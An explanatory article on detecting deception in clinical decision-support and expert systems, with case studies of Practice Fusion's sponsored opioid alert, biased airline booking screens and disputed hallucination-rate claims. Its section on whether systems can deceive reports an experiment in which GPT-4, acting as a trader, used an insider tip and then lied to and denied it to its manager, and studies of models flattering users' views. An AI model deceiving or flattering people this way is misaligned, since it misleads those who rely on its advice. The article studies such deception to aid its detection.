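# Detecting deception in expert systems and diagnostic decision-support tools

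## What deception by a decision-support system is, and why it is hard to spot

A decision-support system is software that advises a person making a decision. Hospitals use many of them, such as alerts that warn of a drug interaction as a doctor signs a prescription, models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, and chat programs that suggest diagnoses. The person still makes the final decision, at least formally.

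An expert system is an older type of decision-support system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge, such as rules or probabilities, to the facts of a case to reach conclusions. In *Counter Deception*, a progress report for the US Office of Naval Research, Courand (1989) used the term for any tool that builds conclusions from symbols or numbers and can display a trace of the steps behind them. This definition excluded purely neural systems, which produced no such trace at the time. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions and hold conversations, now give much of the same advice. They can also produce explanations on request, but these are not traces in Courand's sense. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a model may generate its reasons after it has produced the answer.

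### A rule that misleads without a false word

Imagine that a clinic's record software contains this rule:

> IF the patient has type 2 diabetes
> AND the latest systolic blood pressure is 140 or higher
> THEN show both facts and a list of suitable drugs.

When a diabetic patient has a reading of 146, the alert shows the doctor the diagnosis, the reading and three drugs, with the cheapest at the top.

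Now someone lowers the threshold from 140 to 130. For a patient at 132, whom the doctor might have asked back for a second reading, the screen now shows a warning box and a list of drugs. If 300 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients are at 140 or above and another 200 are between 130 and 139, the alert now fires for 500 people instead of 300. Every word on the screen is true. A doctor who opens the trace will also find a correct explanation of the alert: the patient has diabetes, and 132 is above 130. The trace doesn't record why anyone chose 130, and the doctor can't infer the motive from the number alone, because either threshold is one a doctor could defend.

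Raising the alert threshold to 160 misleads by omission. Patients between 140 and 159 get no alert, and a doctor who has come to rely on the alerts may take the lack of one to mean that nothing is wrong. The system can also mislead with the threshold unchanged, by moving a sponsor's pill from third to first on the list, where a busy reader is more likely to pick it.

Philosophers call a true statement used to deceive a "palter." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Checking the alert's sentences against the patient's chart would find no error, just as checking Mary's answer against Valentino's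 medical record would find none.

### Error, misinformation and deception

An error is an unintended fault, such as a technician typing 104 where the rule should have 140. Misinformation is false or misleading information given without intent to mislead, as when a developer copies an outdated guideline in good faith and the alert passes it on. Deception here means misleading information that serves a goal of whoever produced or altered it, as opposed to a mistake. The rule containing 130 could fall under any of the three, depending on how the number got there. The typing slip is in one way the easiest to find, because an alert set at 104 would fire for nearly every diabetic in the clinic and someone would soon complain, so a person who wants a change to last picks a plausible number.

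Current usage reserves the word disinformation for falsehoods that people create on purpose. *Infodemic*, an article on health information during the coronavirus pandemic, makes this distinction, and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, also counts false information created for profit as disinformation. But an early paper on deceptive advice from diagnostic and decision-support software, *Toward detecting deception in intelligent systems* (Santos and Johnson, 2004), refers to "unintentional disinformation as well as intentional misinformation". This reverses the current meanings, so readers of that paper have to swap the two words.

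The difference between mistakes and deception matters for detection because they leave different patterns. Suppose twenty rules each have a wrong threshold or a misplaced option. If these are honest mistakes, and each is as likely to hurt a given drug company as to help it, the chance that fifteen or more help the company is about 2%, and the chance that all twenty do is about one in a million. Someone working for the company would push the rules in its favour. A single fault is almost no evidence of deception, since half of all honest mistakes would favour the company by chance.

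Honest faults, such as a wrong unit conversion or training data from one unusual hospital, can also bias every recommendation in the same direction. Courand distinguished a system's own mistakes and design biases from deception, even when they happened to favour the enemy. A consistent bias is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to establish deception.

*AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), proposes three signs that a falsehood works as a strategy: it becomes more likely as the reward for it increases, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do, in a way that a controlled experiment can measure. A made-up reference that happened to please a user once would not qualify as deception.

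Shkolnikov offers a simpler comparison, between two ways a model can misreport in a simulated trading task. It can deny an insider trade that it made, or confess to one that it did not make. Only the denial protects its gains. A model that is merely unreliable should make both kinds of false report, so if it often makes false denials but seldom false confessions, that is some evidence that the payoff is influencing its reports. An auditor can apply the same test to the clinic's alerts by comparing the thresholds on rules that lead to the sponsor's drugs with those on rules that lead to other companies' drugs, and checking whether only the sponsor's are loose.

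### How deception gets in

The person who supplies the knowledge can slant it. An expert with shares in a drug company might recommend a value of 130 because it benefits the company, or a developer might arrange the list of drugs to suit a friend. Builders of expert systems have mostly assumed that contributors act in good faith, and a review designed to find mistakes is poorly suited to catching a number that someone chose deliberately.

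A sponsor can pay a developer to bias a system's advice without ever touching the software itself. An opioid manufacturer did this with a pain alert in Practice Fusion's patient-record system. In such a case, the developer knows about the arrangement but the doctor who reads the alert does not.

An intruder or a disgruntled employee can tamper with the rule, or with the data behind a model, after honest people have finished their work. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard classification in computer engineering, divides the faults that people cause into malicious and non-malicious ones. The version reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Pisa further divides malicious faults by whether someone introduces them while building the system or while it is in use. The timing matters because comparing the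 installed software with the approved version will expose a threshold that an intruder changed after approval, but not one that was already slanted when the hospital approved it.

The rule can also be sound while the facts entered about the case are false, and then inspecting the rule will reveal nothing wrong. Courand worried about an enemy who manipulates sensor input. An expert system reasons from the facts it receives, so with the right false facts it will "lead itself down the garden path". The clinical equivalent is someone entering a blood pressure reading as 142 when the cuff showed 128.

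A language model can also give misleading advice that no person planned. Ruhr University Bochum's *AI deception*, a short review of the concept, describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, played a stock trader under pressure. The model received an insider tip, traded on it, and then told its manager that the decision rested on market analysis and public information. When asked directly, it denied having had the tip. Nobody had instructed it to lie. The review also cites studies in which models mirrored users' opinions, and did so more after training on user feedback. In a consultation, such a model would agree with the doctor's first guess. Over a longer conversation, this could turn into steering, which means moving a person towards a choice they would not otherwise make, without telling them.

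### Can a system without intentions deceive?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether a language model can deceive anyone in the full sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition, in which a deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief and knows or believes that it is false. If Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, many philosophers would say she misled him without deceiving him. Others think a person can deceive by accident.

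If deception requires intention, software without intentions cannot deceive. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, makes roughly this argument about lying in *Would AI Lie to You?* (Communications of the ACM). He says that a system has no intentions and so cannot lie, and that when its answers leave something out, the developer or the company made that decision. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on belief instead. They argue that an agent without beliefs "can't really mislead", and that beliefs are hard to attribute to a language model because a change of context easily alters them and because the model readily role-plays situations described to it.

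The opposing argument draws on biology, where animals and plants deceive even though most of them cannot form intentions. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) concludes that human behaviour, too, is deceptive when its function is to mislead. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to software. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, does not require even a potential benefit to the sender. In the version that Ruhr University Bochum quotes, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people further from what they would believe if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think. By that standard, a reordered list of drugs could be deceptive even if every entry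 were correct.

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes a good objection to defining deception by its effects, which is that the definition also covers mistakes. A reference that a model invents because of a gap in its training data can mislead a reader as surely as a bribed expert can. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, adds the requirement that the behaviour occur because the false belief helps the system's goals. This excludes many mistakes, but it may still include a model that produces a falsehood by chance, gets good ratings for it and keeps repeating it, without any strategy about what its users believe.

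Shkolnikov illustrates the objection with two coin tosses. One decides whether a program trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time the program will trade and conceal it, and an observer who judges by behaviour alone would call that deceit, although nothing in the program favours concealment. Shkolnikov also doubts that the GPT-4 trading experiment shows what it seems to show. The prompt supplied the role and the objective, so the model's position resembled that of a person reading out somebody else's misleading script. In Shkolnikov's own experiments on two families of models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without a deceptive mechanism, but other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

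A middle way is to define intention by the reason for a choice, without referring to inner experience. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a definition of this type by Ward and colleagues. An agent causes an outcome intentionally if some other policy would have suited it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In the alert example, the test is what the developer would have chosen if the sponsor's sales were going to rise by the same amount whatever the threshold. If the developer would have been equally content to leave it at 140, the sales were the reason for choosing 130. If the developer would still have insisted on 130 because earlier treatment prevents strokes, the sales were not the reason.

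The working definition given earlier, misleading information that serves a goal of whoever produced or altered it, is closest to this middle way. Where an expert, a sponsor, an intruder or a person entering false data is responsible, the goal belongs to a human being and the philosophical dispute hardly matters. Hendler's developer, who decides what the answers leave out, counts as a deceiver if the omission misleads and serves the company. For a language model acting on nobody's plan, "goal" has to mean whatever its training or instructions reward, whether or not anything inside the model resembles a wish. Philosophers may find that thin, but a clinic mostly needs to know whether the advice will be slanted the same way next week, and it can find that out without settling what the model believes. The definition's drawback is that someone must show whom the slant serves and rule out ordinary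 error each time. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, observes that no computational theory yet fully explains the part deception plays between people and machines.

### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Rare deception is hard to detect because false alarms can outnumber the real cases a detector catches. The base rate is the share of all advice that is deceptive. Suppose a hospital's systems make 10,000 recommendations in a month, of which 10 are deceptive and the rest are honest and correct. A detector that catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 9 deceptive recommendations and about 500 honest ones.

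It catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 5% of the remaining 9,990, which comes to about 500 false alarms, that is, warnings about advice that was honest and correct. Staff who investigate all 509 will find that 9 were justified, or under 2%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of deceptive advice that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest advice that it wrongly flags, then

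share of alarms that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *b*. With the same detector throughout:

| Deceptive recommendations in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Deceptive advice has to make up a little over 5% of the total before an alarm is more likely right than wrong. For alarms to be right even half the time at the original base rate, the detector could wrongly flag only 9 of the 9,990 honest recommendations, a false-alarm rate of under 0.1% instead of 5%. A detector that strict usually misses more of the deceptive recommendations as well.

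The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this trade-off with the screening of US government employees. Its example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the research supported. If the test were set to catch most of the spies, it would flag 8 of them along with 1,598 loyal employees. If it were set to flag fewer people, it would flag only 39 loyal employees but miss 8 of the 10 spies. The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening employees.

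It also noted that medicine sometimes screens with imperfect tests, typically when a more accurate follow-up test exists. In the hospital example, if a second check with the same error rates reviews the 509 alarms, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, about 8 deceptive and 25 honest recommendations remain flagged. Roughly one alarm in four is then right, but one more deceptive recommendation is missed. It is hard to keep the two checks' mistakes unrelated. If both react to unusual prescriptions, they will raise the same false alarms, and the second will add little.

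### Where someone can catch it

A reviewer can look inside the system. For the blood-pressure rule, that means reading the threshold, finding out who set it and on what evidence, and checking whether it has changed since. A language model has no list of rules to read, so researchers search its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for patterns that go with deception. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum warn that if a detector of this type looks for statements the model represents as false, it will miss deception by true statements, which would include Mary's answer about Valentino.

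A hospital that cannot see the vendor's code can still test the system's output. Its staff can reword a case, or change a detail that should not matter, and check whether the answer changes. They can also use peer comparison, a method from Santos and colleagues that predicts a source's answer from those of related sources and treats a large departure as suspicious. All such tests are limited because behaviour alone may not distinguish a sufficiently skilled deceiver from an honest adviser.

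The user may also catch deceptive advice. A doctor, for example, can examine the patient in person, which the software cannot do. Two rates measure how well users judge the advice they get. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to the system's correct advice. The resistance rate is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps that answer against the system's incorrect advice. The two need to be read together, because a doctor who accepts all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, give reason to worry that resistance rates are low. Explanations don't reliably protect users either. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022)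 found that deceptive systems that explained themselves were as persuasive as honest ones.

Records of many consultations can reveal deception that no single consultation would, but only after doctors have written the prescriptions. If prescriptions for one company's pill jump in the month after a software update, or an alert that used to fire for 300 patients now fires for 500, an auditor has a change to explain. Pooling cases also eases the base-rate problem. The 10 deceptive recommendations in the hospital example might all come from one slanted rule, and 9 flags on 10 outputs of the same rule are much harder to attribute to chance than 9 flags scattered among 500 others, provided the detector doesn't wrongly flag that rule's outputs every time for some innocent reason.

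## Documented cases of decision support slanted by its owner or sponsor

### The Practice Fusion pain alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its patient-record software free and earned much of its money from drug companies. From July 2016 to the spring of 2019, the software ran a pain alert that an opioid manufacturer had paid for and helped design. The company admitted this in January 2020 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, part of an agreement that deferred its prosecution. Prosecutors called the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X". In November 2020, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with Practice Fusion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

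Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013. They discussed a tool to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but dropped it. By March 2015, a Practice Fusion salesperson was telling colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading drug was falling because doctors had grown wary of high doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release ones and earned Purdue less. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. They presented the estimate orally and kept it out of the written proposal. One executive wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study". Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, which came from its marketing department.

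The finished product had three prompts. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or who had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a written follow-up plan and appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. Unrelated short-term pains, such as a sprained ankle in May and a toothache in July, could trigger the third prompt if each scored four or more.

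The doctor filled in the plan from a drop-down menu. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the document that set out the criminal charges, reproduces the menu, which listed ten options alphabetically, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers and referral to a specialist. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" came seventh. An auditor checking whether the sponsor's drug was listed first would have found nothing wrong. The menu didn't name a brand, but Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so most of any growth in that market would go to Purdue.

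In January 2016 Purdue's director of e-marketing asked Practice Fusion for a box in which doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping that seeing it would make them reconsider the patient's treatment. Within days a Practice Fusion account manager sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids among the treatments. Neither employee was a physician. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

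In March 2016, almost four months before the launch, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. Staff at both companies read it while designing the alert but left out its recommendations. They also departed from the official quality measure they had attached to their contract as the alert's clinical basis.

| Question | Accepted standard in 2016 | Pain alert |
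|---|---|---|
| When should the doctor write a pain plan? | Whenever an assessment finds pain (quality measure) | Only after repeated scores of four or more, or for chronic pain |
| Which treatments come first? | Non-drug and non-opioid treatments (CDC) | All options on an equal footing |
| Which opioid should a patient start on? | Immediate-release (CDC) | Both types on the same line |
| Who may get an extended-release opioid? | Patients with severe, continuous pain who have taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week (CDC) | Any patient who triggers the plan, including those new to opioids |

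A doctor who knew the guideline could have spotted these departures, but they would have looked like an error or an outdated source. The contract would have revealed the motive, but doctors could not see it. A notice naming the alert's funder would have given them a reason to check the advice more closely. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Intentional bias EHR clinical decision support tools may be criminal*, senior officials of the US health department's inspector general ask how a physician seeing a patient could tell a commercially biased tool from an objective one. They compare using a biased tool to consulting a trusted colleague who is secretly a sales representative. Some users may not have noticed the alert at all. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist near Atlanta who had used the software for five years, did not recall seeing one like it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret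 deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

### What the prescribing data could have revealed

The pain alert fired more than 230 million times. Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors also alleged that it led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Neither document explains how the two groups of doctors were matched, and a doctor with many patients in pain would trigger more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but that doesn't change the company's admission about the alert's purpose.

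Even if the estimate is right, the effect was too small for any doctor to notice in their own practice, and only someone with the pooled records could see it. Tens of thousands of extra prescriptions from 230 million alerts is one for every few thousand alerts. The alert had already reached 97,000 healthcare providers by the end of November 2016, so on average each wrote about one extra prescription, or less, in almost three years.

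Practice Fusion had those records and found what it was looking for in under five months. At a meeting in December 2016, its staff told Purdue that prescribing was moving from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. They also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest figure for any treatment they compared. This is weak evidence about the drugs, because doctors may have given them to the patients who were hardest to treat. But both companies kept the alert running after seeing the figure.

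The companies also presented a poster at a public symposium, reporting that the share of care plans listing opioid therapy fell from 33.1% to 20.2% (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020). The number of opioid plans could still have risen, because the alert also led doctors to write thousands more care plans a month. If a clinic went from 1,000 plans to 2,000, those percentages would mean an increase from 331 opioid plans to 404. A reader who saw only the percentages might have concluded that the alert was reducing opioid use. The companies left out data on actual opioid prescriptions, the sales goal, and the marketers' part in the design. Purdue's involvement in the research was public, so anyone at the symposium could have asked about prescriptions.

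People inside both companies had more evidence. An adviser at Practice Fusion warned in April 2014 that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advertisement did not. In April 2016, a Purdue physician listed concerns, including "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy", but later approved the alert. A Purdue lawyer who attended the December meeting considered pausing the program. Practice Fusion then supplied documents for a legal review, but they did not explain the commercial purpose, and the alert stayed on for more than two years afterward.

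### How investigators found it

Practice Fusion did not report itself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company repeatedly told prosecutors it had found nothing troubling and tried to limit the documents it handed over under subpoena. In November 2018 prosecutors notified it in writing that they did not regard it as cooperating, and they then carried out part of the investigation covertly. The company removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors told it in the spring of 2019 that they were ready to charge it.

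It is less clear how the scheme first drew investigators' attention. Courthouse News reported that Christina Nolan, the US attorney for Vermont, said investigators in her office discovered the case. Prictor (2022), in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, could not establish how the scheme came to light, but notes that whistle-blowers started at least two of four major US fraud investigations of medical software vendors over about a decade. US law lets whistle-blowers sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Australia has no equivalent law, and Prictor doubts that a similar scheme would be as easy to uncover there.

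Practice Fusion paid $145 million in total: a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the $959,700, and about $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil settlement also covered allegations that the company had obtained government certification for its software by deceit and had made thirteen other deals with drug companies for sponsored alerts. These claims remained allegations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. Under the agreement, an independent organization had to approve any future sponsored alert, and the company had to publish the underlying documents. EHRIntelligence reported that prosecutors later accused the company of violating the agreement, and that it paid a further $200,000 and accepted an eleven-week extension.

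### Airline reservation screens

Rivals played a much larger part in exposing the slanted flight displays that U.S. travel agents used in the early 1980s. Several airlines had built computer systems that showed agents the flights on a route and let them book seats. The largest was American Airlines' Sabre, used by agencies with 43% of the industry's revenue, and agencies with another 27% used United's system. Each system also listed competitors' flights, because agents would have had little use for one that did not. *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1985) explains how an owner could list every flight accurately and still favour its own.

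Suppose a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, so it ranks the flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists it below United's. The screen still shows the true departure time. The judges thought a moderately alert agent would not be fooled about which flight was more convenient. But a screen held only eight flights, and such penalties could push a competitor's flight onto the next screen, which the agent had to press a button to see. Many customers did not care much about the exact time, so the agent often had no reason to press it.

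The court said the advantage appeared small but was enough to bring the owners millions of dollars in extra passenger revenue. According to the business case study *Distribution at American Airlines (A)*, American reported a higher figure of $20.1 million a year in extra passenger revenue from its first 200 installations at travel agencies, or about $100,000 per installation. That figure measures the benefit of having a terminal in the agency, and ranking was only one possible source of that benefit.

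Travel agents could have detected the bias by sending the same request to two airlines' systems and comparing the order of the results, but few had more than one system. Competing airlines, however, knew their own timetables and had a strong financial reason to find out why their flights appeared so far down. Both groups complained to Congress. At its request, the Justice Department and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, began investigating in 1982. The department concluded that the owners were using their systems to weaken competition. In July 1984 the board issued a rule forbidding airlines to bias their displays, except against certain foreign carriers. United challenged the rule in court and lost.

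The same proceedings show why a regulator may not want to let a system's owner police deception. Small airlines sometimes listed their connecting flights under a larger partner's name. United called this deceptive and announced it would delete those connections from its system. Travellers might well have misunderstood which airline was flying the plane, but the deletion would also have removed competing flights from United's screens. The board forbade the deletion and kept for itself the power to decide what counted as deceptive.

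Disputes over ranking continued after the ban. The Department of Transportation, which took over the rules, was still dealing with what it called "editing and ranking abuses" in the Federal Register (1997). It noted that it could use the general law against unfair and deceptive practices to act on abuses the rules did not cover. It ended the rules in 2004, twenty years after the board adopted them, but kept the power to act against individual companies, as it explained in the Federal Register (2004).

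### The error rates that Pieces Technologies advertised

A vendor can also mislead a hospital about how far to trust its product. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

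Pieces rejects this account. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement. The settlement also includes the company's denial that it broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024). No court ruled on the dispute, so the case documents only an allegation of deception, which is weaker evidence than Practice Fusion's signed admission.

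Pieces agreed to explain clearly what any accuracy figure in its marketing means and how the company calculated it, or to have an independent auditor check its claims, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). It also agreed not to make misleading claims about accuracy and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end it after one. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement imposed none.

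The hospitals had the summaries and the patients' charts, so they could in principle have checked the error rate themselves, but a rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to confirm. A hospital that reviews 1,000 summaries and finds no severe errors can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised limit. To confirm the limit with the same confidence, someone would have to compare about 300,000 summaries with the charts and find no severe errors. Pieces had produced enough summaries for this, more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

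Evidence against such a claim is much easier to find. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 summaries, a sample of 1,000 would contain a severe error only about 1% of the time. One such error should make a hospital doubt the figure, and a second would make it very hard to believe. The requirement to publish definitions is useful here, because the hospital needs to know what the vendor counts as severe and whether the rate applies to whole summaries or to the individual statements in them. Without published definitions, a vendor could reply that the errors belonged to a milder category.

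### Why the cases give no rate

These records establish that owners and sponsors have slanted decision support for money, and the Practice Fusion documents show it in the participants' own words. The records don't show how common the practice is, because the number of known cases depends on both how many schemes exist and how likely each is to be exposed, and neither figure is available. Fourteen exposed schemes could be 70% of 20 or 1% of 1,400. The base rate, which largely determines whether an alarm is worth believing, could be 70 times higher in the second case.

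Practice Fusion's fourteen alleged deals came out through the investigation of one company, so they are better evidence of a habit there than across the industry. Prictor nevertheless sees in them no reason to think that the opioid scheme was an isolated incident in clinical software. Jacob Reider, a physician who worked at Practice Fusion from about 2009 to 2011 and later helped to regulate such software, offers some support for this wider claim. Telecare Aware's *A Practice Fusion coda* summarizes his account, in which drug companies were already pressing for alerts that favoured their products. His recollection suggests that the temptation was common, but one insider's account can't show how many vendors agreed to such requests.

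The known cases probably don't reflect the number or kinds of cases that occur. Practice Fusion's staff wrote emails about return on investment, and the payment broke a specific law against kickbacks in federally funded health care. A vendor that favours its own products needs no contract with a sponsor and may leave no such evidence. Airlines favoured their own flights, but their competitors lost bookings and could complain. Patients who receive the wrong painkiller seldom learn that a software menu played a part. There are also few records of newer methods, such as placing drug advertisements in the text that a language model processes, which researchers have so far studied mainly by experiment.

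To estimate the rate, auditors would instead need to draw a random sample of alerts from many vendors and trace who paid for each one and who chose its thresholds. The public documents from Practice Fusion, which number more than four hundred according to the U.S. Department of Justice, at least give auditors an idea of what to request: the contract, the edit history and the prescribing data that the vendor shared with its sponsor.

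## Early theory on how an expert system is deceived and what an analyst can do

Prosecutors could read Practice Fusion's contracts and emails, but an analyst who has only a system's inputs and conclusions needs another way to tell whether someone is misleading it. In 1989 the US Navy paid Advanced Decision Systems, a company in Mountain View, California, $49,952 to study the problem, according to the award record, *Counter-Deception Support for Expert Systems*. Courand, who started from what an enemy could physically do, described the work halfway through the contract, when it consisted of definitions, a worked example and plans for tools. Around the same time, a group led by Paul Johnson at the University of Minnesota was studying how auditors catch, or miss, fraud in company accounts, starting instead from how the intended victim thinks.

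### Deceiving a system and defeating it

Courand counts an expert system as deceived only if it reaches a conclusion, an enemy deliberately caused errors in that conclusion, and those errors give the enemy an advantage through people's responses to the conclusion. One defence is therefore to make people's responses depend less on what the system concludes. Suppose the doctor in the blood-pressure example always takes a second reading and decides on that reading alone. Lowering the alert threshold would then waste the doctor's time without selling any more pills. Courand suggested tools to measure and reduce this dependence, so that an undetected deception gives the enemy less advantage.

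An enemy can also defeat a system by behaving in a way that creates a problem too large for it to compute. Users can see that something is wrong when a defeated system stalls, whereas a deceived system keeps working normally. The deceiver needs it to work, and so supplies evidence that it can easily interpret. Courand and a colleague, Tom Fall, thought that the two methods would be most effective together. The enemy would deceive the system for as long as possible, then defeat it just before a surprise attack, when the deception would otherwise be discovered.

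An appendix to Courand's report uses symbols to show how a system that reasons soundly from false facts reaches a false conclusion. Let *B* be everything the enemy does, honest and deceptive, and let *O* be the defender's means of observation, so that the evidence is *e* = *O*(*B*). The expert system, *ES*, assumes that all behaviour is honest and forms the false picture the enemy wants, *T*, so that *ES*(*e*) = *T*. An analyst who checks every step from *e* to *T* will find no mistake. In one of Courand's examples, the Soviet Northern Fleet's true readiness is 0.55 and the Soviets want American analysts to believe it is 0.35.

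To recover the true state, *E*, the defender has to change the evidence, the assumption of honesty, or both. In Courand's description of a failed deception, better observation produces extra evidence, *n*, and an improved system that allows for deception computes *ES*⁺(*e*, *n*) = *E*. For the patient whose record lists 142 when the cuff showed 128, *n* could be the reading stored in the cuff's memory.

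### One submarine or two

Courand's worked example concerns the Typhoon class, Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Past satellite observations suggest that servicing one takes 8 to 13 units of time. Satellites then show a submarine in the maintenance bay for 9 units, with gaps in coverage before and after. The expert system concludes that one submarine has had an ordinary service.

An analyst notices that this is slow. Soviet crews seem to be more efficient at other repairs, such as those on MiG fighters, and American crews are far more efficient at servicing submarines. The analyst wonders whether the Soviets could be servicing two submarines in the time, and tries to construct a story in which they do:

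1. The crew services submarine 1, shuts down its power and switches on a decoy that gives off the same infrared signal.
2. They tow submarine 1 out of the bay and submarine 2 in.
3. They service submarine 2 while submarine 1 waits nearby.
4. They tow submarine 2 out and submarine 1 back in.
5. Submarine 1 powers up, the crew switches off the decoy, and submarine 1 leaves under its own power.

The satellites record one warm submarine that arrives, stays for up to 13 units and leaves.

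The analyst arrives at this story by starting from the supposed goal of two services and changing any part of the plan that is impossible. The bay has room for only one submarine, so the crew must move the first one out, and it has to wait somewhere. If submarine 2 sailed out under power, the satellites would record its heat, so the crew must tow it. The crew also has to switch off the decoy as submarine 1 powers up, or there would be two heat sources in the bay.

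Timing is the tightest limit. Two services at the apparent minimum of 8 units each would take 16, but only 13 are available, and towing takes up some of those. The story therefore works only if a service can take less time than any in the historical record. In that case, the record may come from earlier deceptions, and a system that took its "8 to 13" range from it would accept the next deception as normal.

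Courand proposed software to help with this construction. It would represent each action as a small model listing the conditions the action requires, its results, and the heat or other traces it gives off. For example, a submarine can leave the bay only if it is in the bay, its destination is free and a path connects the two. Afterwards the bay is empty, so another submarine can enter.

Once the story is coherent, the analyst looks for ways it could be wrong. For example, the analyst checks whether the water near the bay is deep enough to tow a Typhoon below the surface, and whether any existing sensor should have detected the tow. If an answer counts against the story, the analyst revises or drops the story. Otherwise, the analyst uses the same questions to decide where to look for new evidence, in this case of a tow, a waiting submarine or a decoy.

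A story is possible only if it fits physical, timing and observation limits. Courand would then judge its plausibility by how hard the deception would be to carry out, considering its cost, the organization it needs and its political difficulty. A trick that the enemy could use in many situations would score higher, because the enemy would have more reason to develop it. That adjustment is open to doubt, since a trick can be useful without anyone having used it. None of these scores includes the base rate, so the analyst can't infer from a high score how probable the deception is. Courand recognized part of this problem, warning that the stories analysts build "may have no bearing on extant deceptions".

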